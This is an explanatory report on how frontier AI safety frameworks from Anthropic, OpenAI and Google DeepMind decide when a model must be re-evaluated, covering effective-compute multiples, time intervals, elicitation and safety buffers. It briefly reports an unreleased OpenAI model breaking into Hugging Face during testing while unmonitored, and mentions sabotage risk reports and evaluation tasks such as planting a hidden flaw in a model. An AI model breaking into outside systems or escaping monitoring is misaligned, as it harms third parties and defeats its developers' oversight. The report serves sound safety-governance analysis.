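# How frontier AI safety frameworks define the model change that triggers new evaluation

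## What a safety framework is and what an evaluation trigger does

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states how it will find and manage severe risks from its most capable models, such as a model helping a novice build a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure largely on its own. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with the Frontier Safety Framework.

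Also in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies of this kind when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit. Four more have joined since. The promise is the main reason frameworks spread beyond the first three developers. Twelve companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI, had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, the research organisation that introduced the idea of such frameworks.

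The frameworks began as voluntary promises. Legislators later drew on them for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to the research institute GovAI in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it bases on its Preparedness Framework, to explain how its practices fit the new legal requirements.

Under most frameworks, the developer names the capabilities that would be dangerous, tests its models for them, and adds protection against theft and misuse when the tests show a model getting close to those capabilities. If the protection is not ready, the developer holds back the release, and under some frameworks it also stops development. These decisions depend on test results, so somebody has to decide when a model needs testing. An evaluation trigger is the condition that obliges a developer to run new dangerous-capability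 tests.

### Why developers do not test every version

Some tests take much more work than others. METR describes how Anthropic checked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, for biological risk. Anthropic ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, measured how far it could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions. A computer can run a question set unattended, but a trial with novices needs volunteers and specialists to judge what they produce. Developers may also have to train a special copy of the model before testing, because testers can learn little about what a model knows if it refuses dangerous questions.

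Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months. In the changelog to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company explains that it changed the interval to six months in October 2024 because the faster pace pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of testing thoroughly and developing better methods. On its web page of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) adds that one round finished three days late because staff were still improving their methods, and that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques. Anthropic is explaining why it relaxed its own rule, and the longer interval was convenient for it, but its account is easier to believe because it includes admissions that count against the company.

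In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. To keep up, it adopted a growing set of automated tests, plus occasional "deep dives" by experts to check that those tests measure the right things. This makes frequent changes easier to handle, but someone still has to decide which ones deserve the experts' time, and a wrong decision either wastes that time or puts an untested model into use.

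### The five parts of a trigger

Every evaluation trigger compares a new model with an old one and sets a consequence based on how they differ. A trigger has five parts, and two triggers that look alike at first can differ in any of them.

1. The reference model is the earlier, already evaluated model against which the developer measures the change. The choice matters most when changes are small. If a developer compares each update only with the one before, ten modest updates in a row may never call for new tests, although the tenth model stands far above the last one that anybody examined.
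2. The measure of change can be an input to training, such as computing power, or the time since the last tests, or the model's capability as shown by quick tests or expert opinion. Staff can count inputs and months without running the model at all, but neither tracks danger closely. Capability is nearer to what matters, and much easier to argue about.
3. The size of change that counts can be a number, such as the fourfold growth in Anthropic's 2024 policy, or a word such as "significantly". With the right data an outsider could check a number. A word leaves the decision with the developer.
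4. The model states covered are the stages of a model's life at which the rule applies. Some rules cover only public releases. Others reach models still in training, or models in internal deployment, meaning use by the developer's own staff and systems.
5. What follows may be a round of testing, a decision about safeguards or release, a publication, or some combination of these.

Under Anthropic's current policy, for example, the company must publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The reference is that whole group of earlier models, the measure is capability, the size is "significantly", the state is public deployment, and the consequence is publication. This rule requires publication rather than testing, but it has the same parts as an evaluation trigger.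 A parallel rule for internal models uses risk as the measure instead of capability.

Anthropic's 2024 policy required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after training. The 2026 publication rule relies on Anthropic's determination rather than numerical thresholds, and it states no method for comparing two models' capability. Anthropic argues for flexibility because specific methods go out of date as research moves on, and its own record supports this to some extent. But a reader outside the company can no longer tell from the rule alone whether a given release should have met its condition.

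### Triggers and thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous capability that requires stronger safeguards. An evaluation trigger determines when a model must be tested, and the test results are then used to judge whether the model has reached the threshold. Writers on the subject sometimes confuse the two because both involve a model becoming more capable.

Suppose a developer's rule requires new tests when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one tested. The developer tests a model in January and finishes a successor in June with five times the effective compute. This meets the trigger, so staff run the tests. They find that the new model gives a biology graduate no meaningful help towards a weapon, which means it has not reached the threshold and the safeguards stay as they were. If the successor had only three times the compute but was much better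 at biology, it might be past the threshold, but the rule would not require anyone to test it.

A framework can have capability thresholds or an evaluation timetable without having both. In METR's count, xAI's framework had thresholds but no timetable, while the framework of Naver, a South Korean internet company, had a timetable but no thresholds.

OpenAI's handling of its Astra model in 2026 shows the later part of the sequence. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after recent internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the higher of its two threshold levels. On 1 September, after further tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find previously unreported flaws and turn them into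 working attacks on a wide range of hardened systems, without a human directing each step. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development as well as at release.

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. It published the report for the model's successor, Opus 4.6, in February 2026, even though it judged that Opus 4.6 did not cross the relevant threshold for automated AI research. So a change in capability was enough to require the report. Anthropic also conceded that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like", which is a reason to tie some duties to changes in capability instead of waiting to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

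### Effective compute, elicitation, buffers and checkpoints

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. It measures how much computing an unimproved method would need to reach the same performance. If actual computing grows by a factor of C and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of A, effective compute grows by a factor of C × A. A footnote in Anthropic's current policy gives an example in which computing and efficiency each triple, for a ninefold "effective scaleup". Twice that rate of progress means two such steps in the same period, so effective compute grows by a factor of 9 × 9, or 81. A is less certain than C because a developer has to estimate it from experiments, while it can calculate C from its own records.

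Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capability through further training, careful prompting, tools, and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it plan, act and try again). Basic techniques missing from some of Anthropic's early evaluations included chain-of-thought prompting, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and best-of-N, where testers take several attempts and keep the best. Elicitation complicates triggers because a model can become more capable in practice without changing. If someone writes better scaffolding for it, for example, earlier test results will understate what it can do. Since 2024 Anthropic has asked its testers to match the effort they would expect from a real adversary, instead of using a fixed share of computing power for elicitation.

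A safety buffer is the margin between the capability level at which a test raises an alarm and the level that is dangerous. Google DeepMind built its first framework around this idea. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes "early warning evaluations" that alert the company when a model approaches one of its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels. The company promised to run these evaluations often enough to have notice before a model reaches a threshold. The buffer and the trigger depend on each other because a model can improve between rounds of testing. The buffer has to be larger than the improvement that the trigger allows without a new test.

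Nobody has shown how to measure that margin well. Anthropic's first policy specified a sixfold buffer, but the company later found that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind. It relied instead on observation and rough forecasts, and dropped the figure from the next version of the policy. This weakens any claim that a particular size of trigger is safe, because such a claim depends on a known buffer.

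A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. Developers save many of them, and the one they test may not be the one they release. Anthropic's 2024 policy also used "checkpoint" to mean a level of autonomous capability at which the company would run additional evaluations and speed up its work on safeguards, without yet having to apply them.

### The versions

Developers revise these documents often, so a statement about "Anthropic's policy" is unclear without a date. Anthropic has published most of its versions since February 2026, when it completely rewrote the policy. OpenAI has published two versions, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) and the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), known as version 2.

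| Developer | Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| Anthropic | 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Six months between full assessments instead of three; a reasoned case in place of pre-set tests |
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | New threshold for weapons development; AI research threshold split in two |
| Anthropic | 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Fewer kinds of insider within the scope of one security standard |
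| Anthropic | 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Complete rewrite; periodic Risk Reports on the company's models |
| Anthropic | 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated AI research |
| Anthropic | 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Power for the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review |
| Anthropic | 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New wording on when a single model needs its own published analysis |
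| Anthropic | 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Another revision of the automated research threshold; a coverage date for each Risk Report |
| OpenAI | Beta | 18 December 2023 | First version |
| OpenAI | 2 | 15 April 2025 | Two threshold levels, High and Critical; automated tests plus expert deep dives |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 17 May 2024 | First version, with early warning evaluations |
| Google DeepMind | 2.0 and 3.0 | Between May 2024 and December 2025 | 3.0 listed as current by METR in December 2025 |
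| Google DeepMind | 3.1 | April 2026 | Revision of 3.0 |

OpenAI's entry will probably not stay at version 2 for long. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company announced on 18 August that the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. The lapse was in monitoring rather than in a rule about when to test, but a developer that relies on its own judgment of whether a model has changed enough to need testing can also underestimate the model, and so skip the tests that would have corrected the mistake.

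## Triggers set by growth in effective compute

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tied testing to growth in effective compute in their first frameworks, but each chose a different multiple. Anthropic committed in 2023 to testing after every 4x increase. OpenAI (2023) set the threshold at any increase above 2x in its beta framework, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2024) set it at 6x.

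The commitments also differ in strength. Anthropic wrote that it "will conduct" the tests, even when a model crosses the threshold partway through training. Google DeepMind was only "aiming" for its interval, and hoped to have the framework working by early 2025. OpenAI made the broadest commitment, to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", and gave a rise above 2x and a major algorithmic breakthrough as examples. Under that wording, a 1.8x rise would still call for tests if it made the model noticeably better. Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added a three-month trigger to catch improvements from fine-tuning.

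Anthropic said it wanted a fixed interval because a company that means to stop just short of a dangerous capability can easily overshoot, since it trains models in discrete sizes and serious tests take a long time. Regular testing limits how much a model can improve between tests.

### From performance to a multiple

Anthropic's 2023 policy names cross-entropy loss as one way to track effective compute. This score measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text in passages it has not trained on, so lower is better. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the loss falls along a power law as compute grows, across several orders of magnitude, as *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts. That regularity lets a developer turn a loss into an amount of compute. None of the three frameworks sets out a full procedure, but the definitions imply something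 like this:

1. Staff train several models of different sizes with the old method and record the compute and the loss of each.
2. They fit a curve through the results.
3. They measure the new model's loss on the same text.
4. They read off the curve how much compute the old method would have needed to reach that loss. This is the new model's effective compute.
5. They divide it by the effective compute of the reference model.

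A small error in the loss produces a much larger error in the estimate of effective compute. If, for example, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, quadrupling the compute lowers the loss by less than 7%, and a 2% error in the loss changes the compute estimate by a factor of 1.02²⁰, or about 1.5. Staff can measure the loss on a given text precisely, so the error is more likely to come from the curve relating loss to compute, which they may have to extend far beyond the small models they fitted it to.

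Google defines effective compute as a single metric that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. It estimates that a 6x increase corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The estimate makes sense if training compute is roughly proportional to model size times dataset size, and if developers increase the two at the same pace, as work from 2022 recommended. Each then grows by the square root of 6, or about 2.45.

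The adjustment for better methods can decide whether a model needs testing. If a developer trains a model with 3x the computing power of its reference model, using a method 1.5x as efficient, its effective compute is 3 × 1.5 = 4.5x that of the reference model. That exceeds Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds but not Google DeepMind's. A 4x rule based on raw compute would not have required a test. If staff had estimated the efficiency gain at 1.3x, the total would have been 3.9x, and Anthropic's compute rule would not have required one either.

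A trigger based on a multiple can also apply to several small updates combined, as long as the developer measures growth from the last model it tested. Three updates of 1.6x each multiply to about 4.1x, so the third meets Anthropic's condition even though no single update would.

### How many tests a large scale-up brings

Suppose a developer increases effective compute a hundredfold, starting from a model it has already tested. Each rule then triggers a new test whenever effective compute has grown by the rule's multiple since the last test.

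| Rule | Growth at which tests fall due | Number of tests | Growth after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (OpenAI) | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 6 | 1.6x |
| 4x (Anthropic) | 4, 16, 64 | 3 | 1.6x |
| 6x (Google DeepMind) | 6, 36 | 2 | 2.8x |

None of these schedules includes a test at 100x, so a compute multiple alone may not require a test of the finished model. The three-month rules could require one from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and OpenAI promised tests before, during and after training.

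In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's plan to check models at every doubling of effective compute and noted that Anthropic had promised a check only at every fourfold increase. He added that if OpenAI intended to draw out a model's full potential each time, the work would be slow and expensive, which is the main argument for a longer interval. Anthropic acknowledged that more dangerous models might warrant testing at every doubling.

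### What the 6x buffer was for

Anthropic aimed for a safety buffer of 6x. To see how this works with the 4x interval between tests, suppose a model becomes dangerous at 600 arbitrary units of effective compute, so the tests should give a warning at 100 units. In the worst case, staff test the model at 99 units and find nothing. The next test, at 4 × 99 = 396 units, gives the warning. Effective compute can then grow by a factor of 600/396, or about 1.5, before the model becomes dangerous. In general, the worst-case margin is the buffer divided by the interval, here 6/4.

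Anthropic wanted this margin so that training could continue safely while staff ran the tests. The time it gives staff depends on the speed of the training run. With a constant number of chips, compute accumulates evenly, so a run that reaches 4x on day 40 will reach 6x on day 60, leaving 20 days for testing. If the tests take 30 days, the results arrive on day 70, when the model is at 7x and may have been dangerous for ten days.

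In a later version of the policy, Anthropic said that testing and the decision that follows should ideally finish within about a month of the model reaching the 4x threshold. With a 6x buffer, a month is short enough only if the run took at least 60 days to reach 4x. Starting the tests late or improving the training method mid-run also uses up the margin. A developer can avoid the problem by pausing the run until the results are in, but then expensive chips stand idle.

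Google DeepMind left a smaller margin than Anthropic. It planned early warning evaluations that it was confident would flag a model before it came within 6x of a Critical Capability Level, and it planned to run them at every 6x increase in effective compute. If the critical level is at 600 units, then in the worst case staff test a model at 99 units, find nothing, and test again at 594. Evaluations that flagged models earlier than promised would leave more margin, but the framework guarantees almost none. The main text of OpenAI's beta framework gives no numerical buffer. Since OpenAI planned tests at every 2x increase, a 3x buffer would have given it the same margin as Anthropic.

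### Why Anthropic gave up the buffer

To build a 6x buffer into a test, a developer has to know how a model with one sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score. Anthropic's 2023 policy shows that the company was far from knowing this. Its test for autonomous capability used tasks that would take a human expert roughly two to eight hours, such as planting a hidden flaw in an open-source language model. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts, and it triggered the alarm if it passed at least half the tasks. Anthropic wrote that it chose the 50% mark to implement the safety buffer, but the policy contains no calculation connecting 50% with 6x.

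How much warning the alarm gives depends on how fast scores rise with compute, which someone would still have to measure for these particular tasks. A 6x increase in compute is about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling adds 5 percentage points to the pass rate, a model at 50% would reach only 63% after another 6x increase. If each doubling adds 15 points, it would reach 89%. The policy also listed only five tasks, which Anthropic called placeholders, so a single extra success moves the score by 20 points.

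In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not established the buffer in one domain. It judged the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, and added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Smooth improvement does make a sudden jump past the warning threshold less likely, but it doesn't establish how wide the buffer is, and Anthropic had committed to a specific width in its policy.

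The same gap affected another clause of the 2023 policy, which let the company write new tests, update the policy and resume training if an alarm was too cautious. This meant that the alarm left a buffer larger than 6x, and staff also had to confirm that the model was not close to dangerous. Staff who could not measure the buffer had no good way to show that it was too large.

The next versions of the policy replaced the figure with judgment. Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements", and to forecast informally how test results would change before the next full round. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could limit further training to less than the usual 4x increase in effective compute.

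Anthropic kept the 4x threshold but dropped the 6x buffer. In 2023 it had justified 4x as smaller than the buffer, so that a test would always happen before a model exceeded it. Without the buffer, this argument no longer supports choosing 4x over 3x or 5x.

### Anthropic's two definitions

Anthropic first defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements to pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. In pretraining, a model learns from a huge body of text, and fine-tuning is the shorter training that follows. The 2.x versions of its framework, in force from October 2024 to February 2026, define effective compute as a ratio. A K-fold increase means that a pretrained model has improved on relevant tasks as much as if Anthropic had multiplied the baseline model's training compute by K.

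The most important change is that the second definition considers only the pretrained model, whereas the first also covered better fine-tuning techniques. Anthropic used a six-month interval to account for improvements made after pretraining, saying it did not yet have a metric to estimate their impact more precisely. A developer could therefore make an old pretrained model far better at dangerous tasks through fine-tuning alone without recording any growth in effective compute.

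Anthropic also changed how it measures growth in effective compute. The 2023 policy suggested using loss on a test set but didn't specify what text the set should contain. Loss on ordinary text reflects how well a model predicts text on many subjects, from recipes to virology, so it may barely change when a model improves in one dangerous field. Under the later policy, Anthropic planned to track performance on a weighted mix of datasets relevant to the capability thresholds, such as coding and science datasets. This mix is more relevant to dangerous capabilities, but an average can still hide a large improvement in one field. Suppose a model improves by the equivalent of a 9x increase in effective compute in science and not at all in coding. If the developer weights the two equally on a logarithmic scale, the combined increase is √(9 × 1) = 3x, which doesn't trigger a new evaluation.

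Anthropic called the way to track effective compute "an open research question" and said it would explore different methods. It also said it might replace the metric with a similar one. So although the policy fixed the multiple at four, the company could still change the metric it applied to.

### Capability gained after pretraining

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimates how much improvement a measure based on pretraining can leave out. It examines techniques applied to a finished model, such as giving it a web browser or having it write out its reasoning, and expresses each gain in terms of training compute. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with a technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C. Compute-equivalent gain works like effective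 compute, but for improvements made after pretraining.

| Technique | Gain, as a multiple of training compute | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having a second model pick the best of 100 answers | More than 26x on a maths test | About 0.05% | 200x |
| Training the model to use a web browser | More than 13x on a question-answering test | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
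| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | More than 9x on many tests | None | 10x |
| Running the model as an agent that searches through possible actions | More than 10x on a coding test | None | About 80x |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science and maths texts | More than 67x on maths tests, about 5x on broader science tests | About 10% | Unchanged |

In the first case, a 6-billion-parameter model with a checker solved more maths word problems than a 175-billion-parameter model without one, though the larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train. Most techniques in the survey improved performance as much as increasing training compute by more than 5x, which exceeds Anthropic's testing interval. For many, the equivalent increase was more than 20x, over three times the company's entire buffer.

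These multiples are rough, and they do not mean that a model became five or twenty times better overall. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and took their figures from other papers, whose authors had reasons to choose flattering tests. The estimate for step-by-step reasoning fell sharply with data from a different set of models. A very high multiple can also mean that extra training hardly helps on that task, which makes any alternative look good. Extra pretraining usually improves a model on many kinds of task, while many of these techniques help with only one. But dangerous capabilities are often narrow too, so a gain confined to chemistry, for example, could still be dangerous. Davidson and colleagues rely on the overall pattern rather than any single figure.

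Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with part of this problem. It required testers to use the best known techniques, and it counted a model as dangerous if post-training work costing less than 1% as much as its training could make it dangerous. The tests should therefore have covered known techniques, but only the buffer or the next scheduled test could guard against techniques invented later. Davidson and colleagues recommended safety buffers for this reason and cited Anthropic's as an example.

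### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2023, developers have relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Compute still helps to predict the results, but the curve is different. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with checkable answers. The researchers fitted a curve to the first 8,000 hours of processor time in each longer run and used it to predict the rest. The curve has one term for how efficiently a method uses compute and another for the level at which performance stops rising.

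That ceiling is a serious problem for effective compute. If the old method levels off at 60% on some test and a new method reaches 70%, no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one. The multiple is defined by that amount, so it has no value. Davidson and colleagues had already noted that their measure is meaningless where more training no longer improves the plain model.

A model's average reward in reinforcement learning does not rise smoothly, so it is hard to forecast at larger scales. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* recounts that earlier work therefore scored a model by its "intrinsic performance", the least training compute needed to match it. This measure is very close to effective compute, so the idea can carry over to reinforcement learning where a comparable curve exists. A developer would still need a way to combine this curve with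 the one for pretraining, and none of the three frameworks provides one.

Inference-time reasoning causes a different problem because it lets a model perform better by using more compute on each answer after training. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) explains that training compute became a reasonable proxy for capability because loss follows it so predictably. But inference compute can substitute for training compute, and the extra training that teaches a model to reason at length can take very little compute relative to the improvement it brings. The paper therefore recommends including inference in any measure of performance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes a similar view. It gave one developer 25% for its account of later enhancements and called for more detail, particularly on reasoning models, since users can often improve their results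 simply by using more compute.

*Beyond Training* (2026) concludes that the claim "training compute determines capability" is now "empirically false at the frontier". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that developers can get comparable capability from much less compute by training a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation). It also reports that fine-tuning typically takes under 1% of the compute used in pretraining.

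Both papers criticise laws that count raw training compute, and only some of their objections apply to effective compute. A developer that measures effective compute through performance will detect gains from more efficient methods or distillation, because the small model scores better than its size would suggest. It will miss gains from longer reasoning unless its tests let the model reason at length. Under Anthropic's second definition, it will also miss reinforcement learning after pretraining.

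According to *Beyond Training*, researchers increasingly agree that training compute is still useful as a first screen but is not enough on its own. The same seems true of the developers' triggers. A 4x increase in effective compute is a good reason to test a model, but an increase of only 2x or 3x is weak evidence that nothing dangerous has changed.

### Whether an outsider could check

To check whether a model had grown by 4x, outsiders would need to know how much compute the developer used, the curve for the old method, and the new model's results on the same tests. For Anthropic's later rule, they would also need the list of datasets and their weights, neither of which the policy gives. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* similarly criticises the beta for not committing OpenAI to publishing its test reports. Mowshowitz thought the framework would work only if OpenAI honoured its spirit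 and did not game the metrics.

Calculations by Davidson and colleagues suggest how far off an outside estimate can be. OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-3.5, so when the researchers compared that model with Orca, a much smaller one, they could only estimate a range of 4x to 24x. They took a midpoint of about 10x. A 4x rule would require one round of tests at the bottom of that range and two at the top.

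## Triggers set by elapsed time and progress in elicitation

A model can become more dangerous after its developer has finished training it, even if its effective compute stays the same. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added three-month triggers for this reason, and Anthropic later extended its trigger to six months. Elapsed time is a poor guide to what a model can do, but anyone who knows the dates of two rounds of tests can calculate it, whereas few outsiders could check a 4x rise in effective compute.

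### How a finished model improves

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, but better prompts and scaffolding can improve its performance without any retraining. Suppose a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 90% of the time. It will complete the whole task in 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰). Now suppose scaffolding catches each failed step and lets the model retry it once. If the second try is as likely to work as the first, the model gets each step right 99% of the time and completes the task in 90% of attempts. Real scaffolding misses some failures, so the gain would usually be smaller.

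Repeating a whole task can have a similar effect. Anthropic chose its one-in-ten pass mark in 2023 because it thought a 10% success rate would be easy to raise. A model with that rate has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, which is good enough for a user who can recognise the right answer.

Testers try to account for the elicitation techniques they know. Under its 2.x policies, Anthropic at minimum fine-tuned a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. When new techniques appear later, the model needs to be tested again.

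Retesting helps while the developer still controls the model. If Anthropic found that it had underestimated a deployed model, its 2023 policy required it to stop deploying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It could not take these steps with a stolen copy, and the thief could use any elicitation techniques developed later. Anthropic included some headroom in its later tests in case the model was stolen in the months after testing, but conceded that these future effects were very difficult to estimate.

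### Three months, six months and "fine-tuning progress"

| Policy | Interval | Improvements it covers | Strength of the promise | Deadline for finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Three months | Fine-tuning, tools and similar improvements | "will conduct" | None apart from the interval |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Six months | Fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including prompts and scaffolding | "will routinely test" | Ideally about a month after the trigger |
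| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Three months of fine-tuning progress | Fine-tuning | "aiming to evaluate" | None |

Anthropic used calendar time because it lacked a metric for progress in elicitation. Time is a reasonable proxy only if that progress is fairly steady, but new techniques tend to produce sudden jumps. If someone publishes a powerful technique a week after a round of tests, months may pass before anyone measures its effect. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer could order a comprehensive assessment early, which helps if the company notices the technique and recognises its importance.

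Google DeepMind's wording, "3 months of fine-tuning progress", is harder to interpret. It could mean three calendar months, or the amount of improvement that staff normally achieve in that time. On the second reading, a company that doubled its fine-tuning effort would have to test sooner. The trigger leaves out scaffolding, so a better scaffold would not by itself trigger a test. But Google does count capabilities that result from reasonably foreseeable scaffolding, so its testers should allow for it when they test.

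Google DeepMind also promised that its early warning evaluations would flag a model before it came within three months' fine-tuning of a Critical Capability Level. Like its 6x compute rule, this leaves almost no margin in the worst case, because the warning period is only as long as the interval between tests. The framework is also unclear about models that gain from both compute and fine-tuning between tests. A model might need either seven times as much effective compute or four months of fine-tuning to reach the level, and so trigger neither warning. A 5x increase in effective compute combined with two months of fine-tuning might still bring it to the level before the next test.

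### The round that finished three days late

The round that overran the three-month interval by three days was one of four lapses that Anthropic disclosed when it replaced its first policy. The company judged the risk from all four to be minimal.

A model's abilities have very little time to change in three days. The company's response matters more, because doubling the interval gave those abilities three more months to improve between rounds. Its argument that frequent rounds took time away from better testing is plausible. If a full round takes a month, for example, a three-month schedule leaves two months for improving the methods, and a six-month schedule leaves five.

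Some of the tests lacked certain elicitation techniques, which supports this argument. A test without step-by-step reasoning can make a capable model look safe, and running the same test every quarter would only repeat the mistake. Anthropic said it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but an employee who had worked on the new policy later said that the tests had missed a significant amount of capability. The employee added that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation would probably not have taken them across. That is a fair defence of tests on the models of 2024, but it gets weaker as models approach a threshold.

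Anthropic may not have had to choose between frequent tests and good ones. Its 2023 policy let staff start with a simple multiple-choice test and run slower tests only if the model did well. The company could have kept quick tests every three months and added a thorough round every six months. But multiple-choice questions would miss most of the gains from better scaffolding, so the quick round would have needed some automated tasks too.

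### When the interval starts and what "routinely" means

Anthropic said the new policy also clarified the interval's ambiguous definition. The 2023 policy required testing "every 3 months" but did not specify whether to count from the start or the end of a round. Anthropic seems to have counted from one completion date to the next, since it called the round late because of when it finished. On that reading, if staff finished one round on 1 March, they had to finish the next by 1 June. If the tests took a month, they had to start by about 1 May.

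From October 2024, the interval determined when tests became due, with another month or so allowed for testing. If one round ended on 1 March, the next would be due on 1 September and end around 1 October. Completed results could therefore be seven months apart, or more if the tests overran.

It was also unclear whether the three-month interval applied to models still in training. Anthropic promised tests "during model training and fine-tuning", but mentioned tests partway through training only in connection with the 4x trigger. If a training run lasted five months and reached only 3x the effective compute of the last tested model, staff might have to test the unfinished model after three months, or they might only have to retest the older, finished one. Anthropic's practice in May 2024 was closer to the second reading. It tested models during training if they reached 4x, and retested its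 most capable model every three months.

Under Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 15 October 2024, staff would routinely make a preliminary assessment of whether a model had met the compute trigger or the six-month trigger. If it had, a comprehensive assessment would follow. The policy led to a dispute over the word "routinely".

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, objected that "routinely" was too vague and wanted Anthropic to promise a comprehensive assessment at least every six months. The Anthropic employee who had worked on the policy replied that it already contained this promise. Stein-Perlman agreed that the company surely intended this, but he wanted wording clear enough that he could tell people Anthropic had committed to it.

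Stein-Perlman was right about the wording. The comprehensive assessment depends on a preliminary one, for which the policy gives no date. Starting the tests is also different from finishing them, so a company that starts on time could still go more than six months between finished assessments. In practice, the vagueness matters less for the calendar trigger than for the compute trigger, because staff can tell from a date that six months have passed but have to measure a model to know that it has reached 4x.

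He thought six months was acceptable for the time being and was more worried about what would happen when models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. He would then want Anthropic to test the final model before deployment, and would be uncomfortable relying on tests from the previous six months. He recognised that this would delay releases and give companies a reason to rush the tests.

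### How much can change between tests

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that the length of task AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months. If growth is steady, task length multiplies by 2^(t/4) over t months, which is about 1.7x over a three-month gap and 2.8x over a six-month gap.

If a developer's best model could complete three-hour tasks at one round of tests, its best model could complete five-hour tasks three months later and tasks of about eight and a half hours after six months. The autonomy checkpoint in Anthropic's 2.x policies was the ability to do a wide range of two- to eight-hour software tasks, so a six-month gap between tests could take a developer's best model from the lower part of that range to beyond the top.

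The right interval between evaluations also depends on the pace of progress. If task length doubled every seven months, a six-month interval would allow growth of about 1.8x, close to what a three-month interval allows when task length doubles every four months. If progress speeds up and a developer keeps the same interval, its models will change more between evaluations.

This calculation is little evidence of how much a single finished model improves, because the trend follows the best model available at each date. It therefore includes new models trained with more compute, some of which would meet the compute trigger anyway. A doubling in task length also does not mean a doubling in danger. Someone trying to make a biological weapon may be stuck on laboratory work that a better programming model cannot help with, but slightly better advice on that work could help them a great deal.

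An estimate in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy comes closer to measuring elicitation. Anthropic estimated average progress between 2018 and 2024 by multiplying 4.2x a year from more computing power, 2.8x from better algorithms and 3x from improvements after training, which gives about 35x a year. It cited outside research for the first two figures but called the 3x figure informal and gave no source for it.

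| Kind of growth | In 3 months | In 6 months | In 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task length, doubling every four months | 1.7x | 2.8x | 3.4x |
| Improvements after training, at 3x a year | 1.3x | 1.7x | 1.9x |
| All three sources of progress, at 35x a year | 2.4x | 5.9x | 8.0x |

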